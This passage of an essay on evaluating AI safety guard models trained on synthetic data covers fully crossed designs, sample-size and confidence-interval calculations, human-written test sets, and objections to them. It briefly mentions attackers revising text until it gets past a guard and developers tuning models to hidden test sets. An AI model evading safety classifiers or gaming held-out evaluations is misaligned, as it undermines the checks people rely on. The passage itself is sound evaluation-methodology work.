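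Each version also needs the same share of safe and unsafe requests. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes earlier research in which fake-news detectors caught model-written fake news more readily than human-written fake news, but also labeled real news as fake after a language model had paraphrased it. On a test with only fake stories, this tendency to label model-written text as fake would have looked like skill at detecting fake news.

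### The closest studies so far

No safety study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used the fully crossed design, though Proebsting and Poliak used it for natural language inference. Safety researchers have varied one side at a time or left out the human-written version.

In their earlier cyberbullying study, Kazemi and colleagues compared training data from three generators and from students, but tested only on the students' messages. Their results show how well each source prepares a classifier for human text, but not how much higher the classifier would have scored on text from its own generator. *SoK* (2025), a review of phishing written by language models, varies the test data but not the training data, because it tests existing detectors. It includes matched human-written and model-written samples, and some of its comparisons change only the generator or only the rewriting method. The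 jailbreak study with the Qwen models varied the generator for both training and test data, but its transfer results compare generators with one another. Checkervarty tested probes on both generated and outside text, but the two sets contained different conversations.

### How many requests the test needs

In the invented example, the gain on human text is only 3 points, which a small test could easily produce by chance. The calculation compares the two guard models request by request, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends. A request scores +1 if A's data turns a wrong decision into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if nothing changes. The gain is the average of these scores.

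Suppose 10% of the decisions change, with 6.5% improving and 3.5% getting worse. The gain is 0.065 − 0.035 = 0.03, or 3 points. Every change has a square of 1, so the average square is 0.10, and the variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

variance = 0.10 − 0.03² = 0.0991

With n independent requests, the standard error is the square root of the variance divided by n. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side:

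95% interval = gain ± 1.96 × √(0.0991 / n)

With 145 requests, the number of new prompts in Young's test of ten guard models, this is ±5.1 points. The true gain could then plausibly lie anywhere from −2.1 to 8.1. With 1,000 requests the interval is ±2.0 points, or 1.0 to 5.0. It excludes zero once 1.96 × √(0.0991 / n) is smaller than 0.03, which means

n > 1.96² × 0.0991 / 0.03² ≈ 423

Even 423 requests would be a gamble. If the true gain is 3 points, about half of all samples of that size will show a smaller gain by chance, and their intervals will include zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, Miller's formula adds 0.842 to the 1.96:

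n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × 0.0991 / 0.03² ≈ 865

| Requests | 95% interval (points) | Chance of detecting a true 3-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | ±5.1 | 21% |
| 423 | ±3.0 | 50% |
| 865 | ±2.1 | 80% |
| 1,000 | ±2.0 | 85% |

Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, assuming a slightly larger variance, and suggests at least 1,000 for new tests. Comparing the models on the same requests keeps this number low. If the two guard models each classified a different random sample of 1,000 requests, the interval around the 3-point gain would be ±3.5 points.

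Measuring inflation takes more requests than measuring a gain, because inflation is the difference between two uncertain gains. In the example, model-written text shares 3 points of inflation. If 10% of decisions also change on B's version, and the changes on the two versions of a request are unrelated, it takes about 835 requests for the interval to exclude zero and about 1,705 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The changes will probably be related, since both versions make the same request, and that lowers the number needed somewhat.

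These formulas apply to accuracy but not to F1, which isn't an average over requests. For F1, a researcher would draw many random samples from the test set, with replacement, and recalculate the gain each time. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, calculates paired confidence intervals and runs significance tests using the item-by-item results that evaluation software already produces.

#### Related requests and repeated runs

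The calculation assumes independent requests, but safety tests often contain many variants of one attack. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error about 1.9 times as large on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages. A correction of that size would raise the number of requests needed from 423 to about 1,500. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases, instead of resampling paraphrases individually. It also cites a finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

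Training is another source of random variation. When Kazemi and colleagues trained the same classifier ten times on the students' messages, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Two runs would differ by more than 2 points over a third of the time, even with identical data. Adding test requests doesn't reduce this variation, so the developer has to train each copy of the guard model several times and average the results.

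A chat model can also answer the same request differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that, when comparing two models on the same test, this variation is usually larger than the variation from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems, a typical comparison could detect differences as small as 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and repeated answers. Wang's data all come from tests with correct answers, and the pattern may be different for refusals.

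Small tests persist partly because generators refuse to write harmful text. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) generated about 300 phishing emails but kept only 88, because safeguards had made many of the others unconvincing. Its detector classified all 88 correctly, but a detector that misses 3% of such emails would still do so about 7% of the time. Discarding the unconvincing emails may also have left the easiest ones to recognize.

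### Building the human-written version

The writers should not have seen the benchmark, the synthetic training data or each other's prompts. They may also imitate sample prompts in their instructions, as SNLI's crowd workers may have imitated the examples in theirs. Toloka's *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons* describes how the company, a supplier for AILuminate, first prepared guidelines and a "golden set" of 200 expert prompts. Such a set is useful for quality control, but it carries the same risk if writers study it. Instructions that list facts and aims, with no sample wording, give writers less to copy.

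It also helps to have many writers contribute a few requests each, and to record who wrote which. The researcher can then treat one person's requests as related when calculating the interval. If the set is divided into a practice part and an official test, splitting it by writer keeps each person's habits in only one part. AILuminate splits its set at random instead.

Messages from real users are more natural than messages written to order, and researchers can use them if they get the users' consent and remove personal details. But harmful messages are rare. If 3.7% are harmful, as in the earlier F1 example, researchers need about 13,500 messages to find 500 harmful ones. People with bad intentions may also be less likely to consent. A sensible compromise is to use real messages for common kinds of request and hire writers for the rest.

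#### Checking for AI-assisted writing

Hired writers may use a chatbot. Proebsting and Poliak cite an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers on a summarization task probably did. In the invented example, suppose 40% of the supposedly human requests came from a model and behaved like B's. The measured gain on "human" text would be 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.2 points instead of 3, so the developer would underestimate inflation.

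Software that detects AI-written text is a weak safeguard. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a detector trained on ChatGPT's answers reached an AUC of at least 0.976 on the output of five unfamiliar models when the subject matter stayed the same. On a second set of questions, another detector fell to between 0.499 and 0.607, which is close to guessing. A third stayed above 0.9 on that set, so researchers should first test a detector on known examples of the kind of text they are checking. Deleting everything the detector flags would also remove work by people who happen to write like a chatbot, which would exaggerate the difference between human and model-written text. It is more reliable to observe the writing process, by having writers use an editor that blocks pasting and records revisions, and by asking them about their drafts.

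#### Secrecy and renewal

A human-written test stops being independent once developers train on it or write synthetic data that imitates it. Keeping the test secret delays this, and the double-blind arrangement that Isaac and colleagues tested can keep prompts from the developer during the test. But each score still reveals a little about the test. A developer who tests 50 versions of a guard model and keeps the best one has tuned it to the hidden set, even without seeing the prompts.

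The set therefore needs regular replacement. MLCommons' *Continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) calls for a pool of contributors broad enough to supply varied, naturalistic prompts as fast as the benchmark needs them, along with quality measures for each prompt and the whole set. New prompts may be harder or easier than old ones, so it helps to run several unchanged guard models on both sets before retiring the old one. If they all score about 4 points lower on the new set, it is probably harder. A drop in only one recently trained model may mean that model was fitted to the old set.

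### Objections to human-written tests

People also leave artifacts in what they write, as SNLI shows, but a human-written test doesn't have to be free of them. A cue that helps both copies of the guard model equally cancels out when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. A cue distorts the difference when it matches the added training data, but people who have never read A's text are less likely to share A's writing habits.

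Human-written training data may also raise scores by matching the style of the test set. In the cyberbullying study, the students' training and test messages came from the same collection of role-plays, so a match in style may explain some of the advantage of training on the students' messages. A test can check for this by using text from two groups of writers who were recruited and instructed separately. If the gain is similar on both groups' text, one group's writing habits are unlikely to explain it.

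A more practical objection is that some harms are too rare, illegal or distressing to collect. The law restricts access to conversations involving minors, for instance, and annotators can suffer from reading abuse all day. But generators have trouble with the same material. At one stage of generating prompts for *Baszta*, a content filter let through only 14 of 200 requests, so the developers fell back on a program that combined verbs, targets, actions and contexts from templates. *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›* (Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko, 2025) used models with altered activations to write toxic text, but the models reused a small stock of insults. Systems trained on this text to rewrite toxic messages politely did up to 30% worse than those trained on human text.

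Role-play, as in the students' chats, can replace some of the real material. A test of requests also needs only the requests, so nobody has to write the dangerous answers. For the most restricted subjects, a developer may get only a hundred or so requests from vetted experts. Under the same assumptions as before, 100 requests give an interval of about ±6.2 points, which is narrow enough to detect a large drop but not a modest one. If the developer can't get even that many, text from generator B is the best remaining option, though the result will probably be somewhat too favorable.

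The strongest objection is that human text may be the wrong target, because language models write more and more real attacks. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that model-written phishing resembles legitimate email more closely than older phishing does. Testing a guard only on older phishing could therefore overstate how well it works.

The test should match the text the guard will receive. Suppose half of the attacks in the invented example are model-written and behave like B's text. The gain on the target text is then 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 points, and inflation on A's version falls from 9 to 7.5. The inflation would disappear only if attackers wrote like A, but they have no reason to use the developer's generator with the developer's instructions, and some will keep changing their text until it gets past the guard. The model-written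 part of the test should come from real attacks where possible. It should also include harmless model-written messages, because ordinary users also have chatbots draft messages, and a guard that treats this style as a sign of harm would block them.

### Cheaper checks

The full experiment requires several training runs and, ideally, more than a thousand requests in three versions. Many questions need less.

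| Question | Cheaper check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do cues alone predict the labels? | Partial-input baseline | Whether the guard model uses them |
| Does the score hold on an unfamiliar source? | Leave-one-dataset-out | Whether style or subject caused a drop |
| Does a particular cue change decisions? | Paired edits with a placebo | Cues that nobody thought to edit |
| Is the gain specific to generator A? | The same requests written by B | Whether the gain reaches human text |
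| Does the gain reach human text? | Both guard models on human-written requests | Why the gain is smaller there |

A developer deciding whether to release a guard model for human users should usually start with the last check. If the gain on human text is large enough to be useful, its exact cause matters less. If the gain is close to zero, the other checks can help identify what the model learned from the synthetic data instead.
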